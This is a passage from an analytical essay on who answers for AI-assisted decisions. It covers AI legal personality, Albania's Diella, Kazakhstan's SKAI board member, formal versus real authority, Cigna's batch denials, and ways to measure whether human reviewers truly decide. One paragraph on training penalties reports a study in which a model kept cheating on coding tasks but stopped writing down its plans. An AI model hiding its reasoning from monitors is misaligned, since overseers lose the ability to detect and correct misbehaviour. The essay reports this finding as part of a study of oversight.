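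This proposal helps the applicant most, who could collect the £3,000 from a solvent insurer. It can also improve later decisions through the premium. If the insurer expects two wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications, at £3,000 each, it must charge at least £6,000 per 1,000 applications. Halving the errors would save the lender £3,000. The insurer can also require records before renewing the policy, which gives the lender a reason to keep good ones.

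A flat premium would weaken these incentives. Copies of one popular model could also share a fault that leads to claims against hundreds of lenders in the same week, and insurers charge heavily for losses that occur together.

A bond works similarly, except that the lender loses its deposit if the decision is bad. The lender controls the software, so the deposit has to be the lender's money to have much effect, and putting it in the software's name would change nothing.

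### Penalties in training

In reinforcement learning, developers can deduct points for bad decisions, which changes later conduct even though the model owns nothing.

Suppose developers give the lender's model 200 points for each loan the borrower repays, deduct 2,000 for each default, and give nothing for a refusal. If *p* is the chance of default, approving a loan earns 200(1 − *p*) − 2,000*p* points on average. This is positive when *p* is below about 9%, so the model scores best by refusing applicants above that risk. If the developers also deduct 300 points for refusing somebody who would have repaid, approving scores higher on average than refusing when 500(1 − *p*) is greater than 2,000*p*, and the cut-off rises to 20%.

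But the lender can learn directly who would have repaid only by lending to some applicants the model would refuse. The developers also chose the figure of 300.

Penalties can also train a model to hide its misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its plan.

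Retraining a model does not compensate the applicant, and it affects a later version than the one that made the mistake. Regulators can also order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which had built facial recognition models from its app users' photos. Deletion does affect the software itself, but the company bears the loss.

| Proposal | Reach | Conduct | Compensation | Account | Whose stake? |
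|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality with assets | The registered entity, whichever model it runs | Only if the lender responds | Until the account is empty | From the lender's staff | The lender's |
| Sanctions on an ownerless agent | The copy that the court can find | Only if the agent plans ahead | Until its funds run out | Perhaps from tests on seized software | The agent's |
| Rights to own and trade | The agent, if nobody replaces it | Only if money serves its goals | From its earnings | None guaranteed | The agent's, if its operator cannot take the money |
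| Insurance or a bond | The operator | Through premiums or a lost deposit | Up to the policy limit or deposit | From records that the insurer demands | The operator's |
| Penalties in training | A successor model | Yes, for whatever the developers measure | None | None | Nobody's, apart from the cost of retraining |

### Shields and new claimants

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against giving AI systems legal personality. One of their main worries is that people would use electronic persons to escape liability. In the lender's case, the 40 applicants together lose £120,000 and the software's account pays £50,000 of it, so the lender may avoid paying the remaining £70,000.

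Supporters can reply that subsidiaries create the same problem, and that legislatures can require a minimum amount of capital or insurance. A better reply is that the AI system could be an additional defendant, so that the applicant can still sue the lender. The system would then no longer protect the lender from liability, but most of the reason for having an electronic person would also disappear when the owner is solvent.

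Leibo and colleagues avoid much of the objection by concentrating on agents whose owner has died or cannot be identified, where the case for personality is strongest. But a rule that applies only when nobody can find the owner rewards owners who hide. A legislature would have to combine it with another measure, such as requiring hosting companies to know who runs each agent.

The other drawback is that a legal person can make claims as well as face them. Companies can too, but copying software is much easier than building a company. If registration were automatic, an operator could create 10,000 legal persons in an afternoon and have them all sue a competitor. These legal persons could also accumulate property indefinitely, since they need never cease to exist.

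One answer is to split the bundle of rights and duties, letting people sue AI systems without letting AI systems sue people. Salib and Goldstein could not accept that, because an agent that cannot enforce a contract has little reason to rely on one. A legislature that only wants to give victims someone to sue can therefore grant AI systems much less than one that wants them as trading partners.

Lawmakers can also recognise the power of AI systems without making them legal persons. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating certain advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This avoids creating new parties that can bring legal claims, but classifying an AI system this way does not by itself give it anything to lose.

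### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

An office is also something its holder can lose, and two governments have given one to an AI system. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, the virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as a minister. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he formally answers for Diella.

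The title was still in use more than a year later. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), a report by the public broadcaster on 17 November, described "Minister Diella" as presenting a new model for centralised procurement.

The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes a more limited role for Diella. Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system, so most of what he described was still planned. Businesses would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding, because Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, drawing on more than 40 public registers. Diella would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. But according to the agency's summary, humans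 will still make the decisions. Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

On that description, Diella will prepare decisions and people will commit to them, although a system that supervises the evaluation of bids could decide many awards in practice. Holding the office gives Diella no stake, because if a tender goes wrong, Rama can withdraw the title and keep using the software.

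The people behind Diella face more risk. The agency that created it is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. If these allegations led to convictions, officials would bear the penalties.

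### SKAI, a board member in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's state holding company and controls much of the country's oil, uranium, rail and electricity business. The government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. It says that SKAI is built on a Kazakh language model and analyses the decisions the board has made since 2008. Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial matters. SKAI first took part in a meeting that October, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

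A vote is much closer to commitment than Diella's role is. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of its annual report, records that SKAI took part in six of seven meetings in 2025. The board decides by simple majority, and SKAI's vote matters most when the seven human members split 4–3, because it can then turn a majority into a tie. Attendance figures can't show whether this has happened.

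It is doubtful that SKAI can lawfully be a director. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, notes that under Kazakhstan's company law "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the Fund cited a special statute under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov answers that this provision establishes who elects directors and does not change who is eligible, which is the better reading given the wording of the two provisions.

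Voting by ballot also raises the question of whose signature is binding. In 2025 the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in absentia, with members voting by ballot. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, so somebody has to upload the papers, configure the system and sign for it. Directors may not delegate their functions, however, and Ospanov warns that this human help could count as delegation.

The company law allows a challenge to a board decision only from a shareholder or from a director who was absent or voted against it. The government is the sole shareholder and chose SKAI, so a challenge would probably have to come from another director. Ospanov nevertheless advises investors who do business with the group to consider getting a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because of SKAI's part in it. SKAI has no money, so someone else would have to make the promise.

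Samruk-Kazyna no longer seems to count SKAI as independent. *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report, lists four independent directors, all of them people, and describes SKAI only as a member. This description is more accurate because SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of Samruk-Kazyna's portfolio companies.

The Fund's human leaders are exposed to sanction, as later events showed. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that investigators detained the Fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on 11 November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Zhakupov had sat on the board with SKAI and had praised its arrival as the moment when "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". The president appointed a new chief executive on 1 December and ordered reform proposals within a month.

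The government could remove SKAI from the board too, but it is hard to say what the software would lose. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* also uses the name SKAI for the Fund's wider set of AI tools, which the Fund could keep using after the removal.

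## Giving the person who signs real authority

A person or an AI system can hold an office without deciding much. A loan officer, for example, has the right to approve or refuse every application, but one who clicks through 400 recommendations may have decided very few of the applications. Economists call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the outcome "real authority". A sign-off, a person's approval of an AI system's output, always uses formal authority but may involve no real authority.

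### How an adviser comes to rule

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain the difference between formal and real authority by who has information. A principal has the right to choose a project, and an adviser studies the options. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the adviser with probability *e*. If the principal knows, she picks the project she prefers. If only the adviser knows, the principal approves whatever the adviser proposes, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The adviser therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

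Suppose *e* is 0.95, as it might be for a good AI system.

| Who knows what the projects are worth | What happens | Chance if *E* = 0.1 | Chance if *E* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, with or without the adviser | She picks her own favourite | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Only the adviser | She approves the adviser's proposal | 0.855 | 0.475 |
| Neither | Nothing | 0.045 | 0.025 |

The principal has the same formal authority in both columns and could overrule the adviser every time.

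The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each of them learns either everything or nothing, and knows which.
- One person's chance of learning doesn't depend on whether the other has learned.
- Some projects are so bad that a person who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick one.
- Their interests overlap enough that the adviser's favourite is better for the principal than no project.
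- Nobody can describe the right project in a contract beforehand.

A loan officer's case fits most of these fairly well, except that officers usually know a little about each file. The software has no interests, but its builders gave it a target, and a target such as "no missed payment within 12 months" can differ from what the lender wants, much as a person's interests can.

In this model, approving blindly is the best an ignorant principal can do, so telling her to be more independent would be pointless. Aghion and Tirole mention one exception. If a project would harm the principal, and the adviser can prove facts about it, she can refuse to approve anything until the adviser rules that project out. A loan officer could likewise refuse to sign until the system shows that the default on file belongs to this applicant and not somebody with the same name.

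The principal also chooses how much to learn, and she learns less as her adviser improves. She keeps learning until (1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*), where *B* is the value of her favourite project, *α* is the share of that value she gets from the adviser's favourite, and *g*′(*E*) is the marginal cost of becoming better informed. Suppose *B* = 1, *α* = 0.9 and *g*′(*E*) = *E*. If the adviser knows the answer half the time (*e* = 0.5), she chooses *E* = 0.55 and the adviser's choice prevails in about 23% of cases. If *e* = 0.95, she chooses *E* = 0.145 and the adviser's choice prevails in about 81%.

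She is better off in the second case, where her expected payoff, after subtracting the effort of learning, rises from about 0.60 to 0.87. A lender whose officers stop reading because the software is good may therefore be acting sensibly by its own calculation. But that calculation leaves out the applicants it wrongly refuses, and the lender may still be telling them that an officer decides.

### Four conditions for a real decision

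If the lender wants its officers to decide, the first thing it has to change under the model is their **knowledge**. An officer needs the evidence behind the score and enough training to see when the evidence doesn't support the score.

Acquiring knowledge takes time. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. Suppose an officer has a 37-hour week to deal with 400 files and needs ten minutes to understand each one. The officer can understand only 222 of them. However skilled the officer is, *E* cannot exceed about 0.55, and software with *e* = 0.95 will settle at least 42% of the cases.

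The officer also needs the power to change the outcome. In the basic model, the principal can overrule her adviser without any loss to herself. Aghion and Tirole also describe a version in which the adviser acts first and the principal loses something by stopping the project, so she steps in only when letting it continue would be worse. An officer who has to write a new letter and find a second signature before approving a loan against the recommendation will leave the smaller mistakes uncorrected.

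Finally, there should be **no penalty for dissent**. The officer is also an adviser, with the credit director as principal. In the model, an adviser works until (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*), where *b* is what the adviser gains from having their own choice go ahead and *E* is now the director's chance of stepping in. If the director steps in half the time, studying a file is worth half as much to the officer as it would be if the director never did. Reprimands weaken the officer's incentive further by reducing *b*. None of this changes the software's effort, because it computes the same score whether or not the officer ignored the last one. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for leaving subordinates alone is that interference discourages initiative, so it supports protecting the officer's discretion but not the software's.

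### The British and European tests

In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO's draft guidance rules out late reviews and spot checks. It says that the person should be able to influence the outcome, have discretion and authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind it. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person was involved. In one of the guidance's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager's involvement counts as meaningful even though all the evidence came from the system.

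The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between its maker and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Article 26 requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

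| Condition | UK draft guidance | AI Act, Article 14 | AI Act, Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training, and attention to the relevant data | A system that people can understand and interpret | Competence and training |
| Time | Review before the decision takes effect | Nothing specific | "Support", which could include time |
| Power to change the outcome | Influence, discretion and authority | Ability to disregard, override or stop | Authority |
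| No penalty for dissent | Implied by "discretion", at most | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

All three texts cover knowledge and power fairly thoroughly but barely address time or penalties. A lender could train its officers well, give them an override button and write their authority into a policy, then set a target of 400 files a week and query every override. It would still have a respectable case on paper. To test that case, a regulator should ask how many files each officer handles per hour and what happened to the last ten officers who disagreed with the score.

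In the UK, an organisation can in most cases lawfully make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and get a person to intervene. The AI Act instead requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure human oversight and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

### Employers who thought their tools only advised

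The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers about automated hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. According to its *Recruitment rewired*, many were probably making solely automated decisions, though most of them thought they weren't. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that they saw their tools as support for decisions, because a hiring manager looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose who went through.

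But the managers often had little reason to look at low scorers. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager every candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. The manager may still have made a genuine decision about every green candidate.

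This manager has the knowledge and power to decide but not the time. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. One recruiter would need about 22 weeks to read them all at five minutes each. The regulator noticed the tension between efficiency and human involvement most when employers were rejecting people. This is to be expected, because successful candidates will meet several people anyway.

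Employers who didn't think they were automating decisions had not put the legal safeguards in place, although many had an ordinary procedure for contesting a rejection. The ICO says they can either apply the safeguards or make sure that someone is properly involved in every decision about a candidate. The company with 10,000 applications would probably be more honest if it admitted that its early rejections are automated, and a rejected candidate would gain more from a right to have someone review the decision than from a manager's glance at a red square.

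These findings come from employers who volunteered to talk to the regulator, which did not audit them, examine what happened to candidates, or report how many employers fell short. Employers who volunteer are probably more careful than average, so typical practice could be worse than the findings suggest.

Organisations' own reports are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 67% said they checked it significantly. However, the employers with the dashboards could have given the same answer in good faith.

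### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known allegation of signing without reading concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica on its review system, PXDX. An algorithm flagged tests and procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for a patient's diagnosis. Former employees said company doctors then signed the denials in batches. They spoke on condition of anonymity, according to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). Most of the tests cost a few hundred dollars, and the former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal.

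Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats the investigation's main figures. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

If the figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. That is enough time to review at most 0.4% of them carefully, at five minutes each, with no time left for the rest.

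Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect". A former official who helped conceive the program said the team had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

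No court has yet decided who is right. Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge also held that none of the six named plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits, but let them try again. The ruling addressed only the patients' complaint and made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August dropped one plaintiff and left two. Later that month, the parties asked for more time in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They have yet to argue whether the two can represent a wider class.

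Even on the former employees' account, the doctors had formal authority over every denial. Their *E* would have been close to zero, so the list of acceptable tests would have determined the outcome of nearly every claim. An insurer could defend a denial as the application of a sensible rule, since whoever wrote the list may have thought hard about it. But the insurer should then name the people who wrote the rule and let patients challenge the rule, because a doctor's signature suggests that somebody considered the patient.

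### Caveats lost before the signature

Giving people enough time to read doesn't help if the document leaves out what they need. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model knows when she is ignorant, but an executive with a clear two-page briefing may mistakenly feel well informed.

Hill uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of caveats as a finding passes through a chain of competent summaries from analyst to executive. This loss creates a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds a sound decision needs and those the person signing can find, understand and challenge. For example, an analysis may find, with moderate confidence, that Option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and one supplier remains available. By the time this finding reaches the executive, it may read "analysis identifies Option A as optimal".

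If each of four successive summaries keeps a given caveat 80% of the time, and the losses are independent, the caveat reaches the executive only 41% of the time. AI systems can add more summaries to the chain and make each one look finished.

Hill distinguishes this gap from the shortening of a document, since a one-page summary can keep every caveat that matters and a 90-page report can bury them. The gap also differs from the difficulty of seeing how an AI system works. Even if the lender's scoring model comes with a full explanation, the board has a large gap if a manager's slide leaves that explanation out. A model that no one can interpret may leave only a small gap if the board sees how well it performed on past loans and where it failed.

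The idea also applies to people who sign policies instead of individual decisions. Hill doesn't expect an executive who has already approved the thresholds to inspect every output. At the lender, the credit director needs the caveats about the minimum score, such as the fact that the analysts tested it on very few self-employed borrowers. The officer needs the caveats about the applicant.

Asking for a second opinion may not restore the caveats. Several AI summaries can appear to confirm one another while repeating the same premise, and a model that argues the opposite case may still rely on the same sources. Hill suggests consulting operational evidence or the people affected. If the person signing can't get adequate grounds, Hill thinks a smaller or more reversible commitment may be better than asking for more documents. The lender could offer a recent immigrant with a thin credit file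 £2,000 now and review the rest after six months of payments.

Hill's theory makes the testable prediction that bad commitments become more likely as the formation–authorisation gap widens, even when the analysts are equally good and everyone trusts each tool to the right degree. If that turned out to be false, "formation–authorisation gap" would be a new name for poor analysis or misplaced trust.

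### A signature without authorship

*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) argues that a person can have full power to override a system and still not be the author of the decision. For example, a firm trains a hiring system on its old records to predict who will be a "high performer". The system ranks the applicants, and a recruiter decides whom to advance and may override the ranking at any point. The firm can say exactly who signed. But the recruiter never examined what "high performer" meant in the data, and by the time the ranking arrives, what makes a good candidate already seems settled.

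Walton argues that keeping a human in control lets us trace a decision to somebody, but doesn't ensure that this person judged the standards behind it. Blaming the recruiter would then be closer to scapegoating, a problem other writers call the "moral crumple zone". Better software makes this problem worse, because a recruiter who checks a system for a year and finds it right has good reason to stop checking, and will probably have stopped by the time it goes wrong. Walton compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle. A part kept performing outside its tested limits and coming back intact, and each return made the next launch look safer.

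One could object that employees have always applied standards they didn't write. A recruiter in 1990 worked from a job description, and a loan officer from a credit manual. Lending would also be chaotic if each officer decided afresh what counts as a good borrower. Walton can accept most of this, because the argument is compatible with an institution settling some matters in advance. Walton identifies five points at which somebody has to exercise judgement: choosing the system's purpose, setting the standards its output must meet, checking the output, deciding to act on it, and settling the final form that someone answers for.

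The lender can divide these responsibilities. Its board chooses the purpose, including how much a wrongly refused applicant matters. The credit director sets the standards and answers for the minimum score. The officer checks the file, accepts or rejects the recommendation, and answers for the letter. Walton rightly objects when one of these responsibilities is left unassigned. For example, an engineer might pick "missed a payment within 12 months" as the target because the data were convenient, and nobody with authority ever considers whether it is the right one. The title's claim that no one authored the decision is too strong for that case, since the engineer did choose the target. But the engineer had no authority to choose it for the lender and will never have to defend it to an applicant.

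### The price of disagreeing with the machine

An officer with knowledge, time and power may still follow the software because disagreeing is risky. If a borrower defaults on a loan that the officer approved against the recommendation, the file contains a warning that the officer ignored, whereas an officer who followed the recommendation can point out that the software was wrong too.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that such fears are reasonable in medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people whether a radiologist was liable for missing a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain bleed case. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the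 story mentioned no AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong reduced the effect. When some participants learned that half of the system's alarms were false, liability in the version where the AI had found the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, according to the radiology software company AZmed. Their response was sensible, because a radiologist who dismisses an alarm from such a system will be right half the time. A hospital that doesn't know its system's error rates therefore leaves its radiologists without a good defence.

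How radiologists review scans also affects whether jurors find against them. Radiology Business's *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist when the scan had been reviewed once, and 53% did when it had been reviewed twice. The extra reading time therefore protects the doctor legally, even though the bleed was missed in both cases.

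Bernstein's participants considered only cases in which the radiologist had missed something. A doctor who follows a false alarm may order an unnecessary scan or operation, and a jury might punish that too. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested both accepting and rejecting advice. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same choice. The average ratings from 1,202 American adults were as follows.

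| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreement with the AI added 0.42 points for either dose, more than the 0.29 points added by giving the standard dose. Both gaps between the columns are statistically significant. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an American experiment from March 2020, used the same scenario and found a similar result. German courts rely on doctors as experts, and among 248 German doctors, agreement with the AI clearly helped only when the dose was non-standard, whereas among German adults it clearly helped only when the dose was standard.

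The differences are modest, and real jurors hear experts and deliberate before they vote. These studies also measure how people judge doctors, so they don't show whether doctors change what they do.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studies actual decisions by judges in Kentucky. The state has used a formula to score defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, so judges could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not require low- or moderate-risk defendants to post money bail to get out of jail. Judges could still decide otherwise, and the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

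Albright compared the change in decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50%. Part of that rise may have come from another part of the policy, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that judges had already been doing so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the border between moderate and high risk. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious to any judge.

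Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would bear for mistakes. Suppose a judge weighs the blame for releasing someone who reoffends at 10 and the downside of setting bail at 2. The judge will be lenient when the risk of reoffending is below 20%. If half the blame shifts to the recommendation, the 10 falls to 5 and the limit rises to 40%, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant.

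The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have read the recommendation as a statement of how much risk the state was willing to accept, or followed it to save effort. The additional lenient decisions weren't necessarily wrong either, since judges who fear blame may set bail too often when they decide alone. The study shows that advice can change what experienced decision-makers do even when it contains no information about the case.

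Loan officers probably have an incentive to refuse applicants, because lenders see defaults but not the good borrowers they turned away. Requiring written reasons only for overrides makes this worse. A lender can require equally short reasons for agreeing and disagreeing with the software, review a sample of both, and tell officers in writing that a sensible override will not count against them if it turns out badly. It can also show the estimated risk without a recommendation, as Kentucky did before 2011. Officers would then be less consistent with one another, but they could no longer cite the software's advice as the reason for a refusal.

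## Measuring whether the person decides

A lender can give its loan officers training, time and permission to disagree with the software, and still not know whether they use any of it. To find out, it has to measure what officers do with the software's recommendations. Surveys of how much officers trust the software aren't enough because, as Hill points out, trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. An officer may distrust a score and follow it anyway to get through the day's files.

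### Five measures of reliance

| Measure | Definition | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation | How often the outcome is the same as if the lender had simply obeyed the software | Whether the software influenced the officer |
| Override rate | Share of cases in which the officer departs from the recommendation | That officers can and do depart from it | Whether they were right to |
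| Switch rate | Of the cases where the officer at first disagreed, the share in which they adopt the software's answer | How strongly the recommendation moves the officer | Whether they switch in the right cases |
| Weight given to advice | Distance the officer's estimate moves toward the software's, divided by the gap between them | Partial influence on a number, such as a risk | Whether moving was wise |
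| Time per case | How long the officer has the file open | That the officer could not have read it | That the officer thought about it |

For yes-or-no decisions, the agreement and override rates add up to 100%, so a lender that reports both has reported one fact twice.

The weight given to advice works well as a measure for numerical estimates. If a loan officer puts the risk of default at 10%, sees the software's estimate of 20%, and settles on 16%, the officer has moved six of the ten points toward the advice, a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Averages can mislead, because an average of 0.5 may describe officers who all move halfway to the software's estimate, or a team in which half adopt it and half ignore it. The measure is also erratic when the two initial estimates are close. An officer who begins at 10%, sees 11% and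 ends at 13% gets a weight of 3.

Review time is better evidence that someone did not consider a case than that they did. The 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna would be too short to read a claim, but ten minutes with a file open may include a phone call. Comparing the same officer's times across files is more informative. An officer who spends no longer on files where the software's advice surprises them is probably not weighing that advice.

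Calculating either the switch rate or the weight given to advice requires the officer's opinion before they saw the software's score. Most lenders never collect that opinion, since the score appears as soon as the file opens. Collecting it takes time, and people who have written down an answer may then defend it. A lender could limit both problems by initially hiding the score on a random tenth of the files.

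### An officer who agrees with the software 95% of the time

Suppose an officer records a yes-or-no view on each of 1,000 applications before seeing the software's recommendation. The two match on 800 applications and differ on 200. The software later turns out to be right in 120 of those 200 cases, and the officer in the other 80. After seeing the recommendations, the officer switches to the software's answer in 110 of the 120 cases where it is right and in 40 of the 80 where it is wrong.

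On the 200 disputed cases, the officer's first answers were right 80 times and the software's 120 times. The officer's final answers were right 150 times: in 110 cases the officer correctly switched to the software's answer, and in 40 the officer correctly kept their own. Across all 1,000 cases, the officer's final decisions matched the software's 950 times. An auditor who saw only that 95% agreement would suspect rubber-stamping, even though the officer was right in 30 more cases than the software.

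Different officers could respond to the same recommendations in other ways.

| Officer | Switches when the software is right (of 120) | Switches when it is wrong (of 80) | Final agreement | Right on the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 110 | 40 | 95% | 150 |
| Indiscriminate | 90 | 60 | 95% | 110 |
| Obedient | 120 | 80 | 100% | 120 |
| Stubborn | 0 | 0 | 80% | 80 |

The indiscriminate officer has the same agreement rate as the selective one, the same override rate (5%) and the same switch rate (75%). But this officer is as likely to give way when the software is wrong as when it is right. This amounts to rubber-stamping with some random refusals, and it gets ten fewer cases right than always following the software would. With these numbers, an officer with a 95% agreement rate could get anywhere from 70 to 170 of the disputed cases right.

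Two further figures distinguish the officers. The selective officer switches 92% of the time when the software is right and 50% when it is wrong, a gap of 42 percentage points, while the indiscriminate officer's gap is zero. Of the selective officer's 50 overrides, 40 are correct, compared with 20 of the indiscriminate officer's 50. When there are only two possible answers, overriding the software gives better results than following it only if more than half of the overrides are correct. A lender that can track only one number should track the share of overrides that are correct.

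These measures cannot detect errors in the 800 cases on which the officer and the software agreed from the start. For example, both may be wrong to count frequent house moves against a person. The measures also do not test whether the file is complete. Even an officer with an excellent record of switching cannot react to a caveat that an earlier summary left out.

### Judges with and without a risk score

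The example assumes that the lender eventually learns who was right, but a real lender learns this only for the loans it makes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It affects courts too, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done if the judge had released them without bail.

Part of the solution is to randomize whether the person sees the AI's advice. Suppose the lender randomly picks 500 of 1,000 applications to show with the recommendation and hides it on the rest, and officers make 300 loans in each group. With the recommendation, 270 borrowers repay and 30 default. Without it, 260 repay and 40 default. Because the assignment is random, each group should contain about the same number of applicants who would repay a loan. The group with the recommendation has ten more of them among its borrowers, so it must have about ten fewer among the applicants it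 refused. The recommendation has therefore prevented about ten defaults and ten wrongful refusals, which the lender can work out without knowing the total number of wrongful refusals. Luck could easily produce such a difference in groups this small, so a real trial needs more cases.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The AI was a simple formula, the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or accept a signature with no money up front. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the scores and the recommendation.

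| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Audits of human oversight usually lack the figures in the left-hand column, which show how often a judge agrees with the recommendation without having seen it. Here the judge did so 70% of the time, because some defendants are obviously safe or unsafe to release. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. Anyone who saw only the 75.5% would greatly overestimate the formula's influence.

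The judge's error rate did not improve, and the judge's overrides of the formula were not clearly correct. But the formula alone would probably have done worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for its error rate, because nobody knows how the defendants who got cash bail would have behaved under the formula's more lenient recommendations. The range was still narrow enough to show that the formula would have recommended cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge imposed it unnecessarily. The same was true of Llama 3, an open language model that they prompted with the same inputs. That comparison provides little evidence about current models, and Llama 3 had none of the information a judge can learn at a hearing. The data were also interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues offer the results as an illustration of their method.

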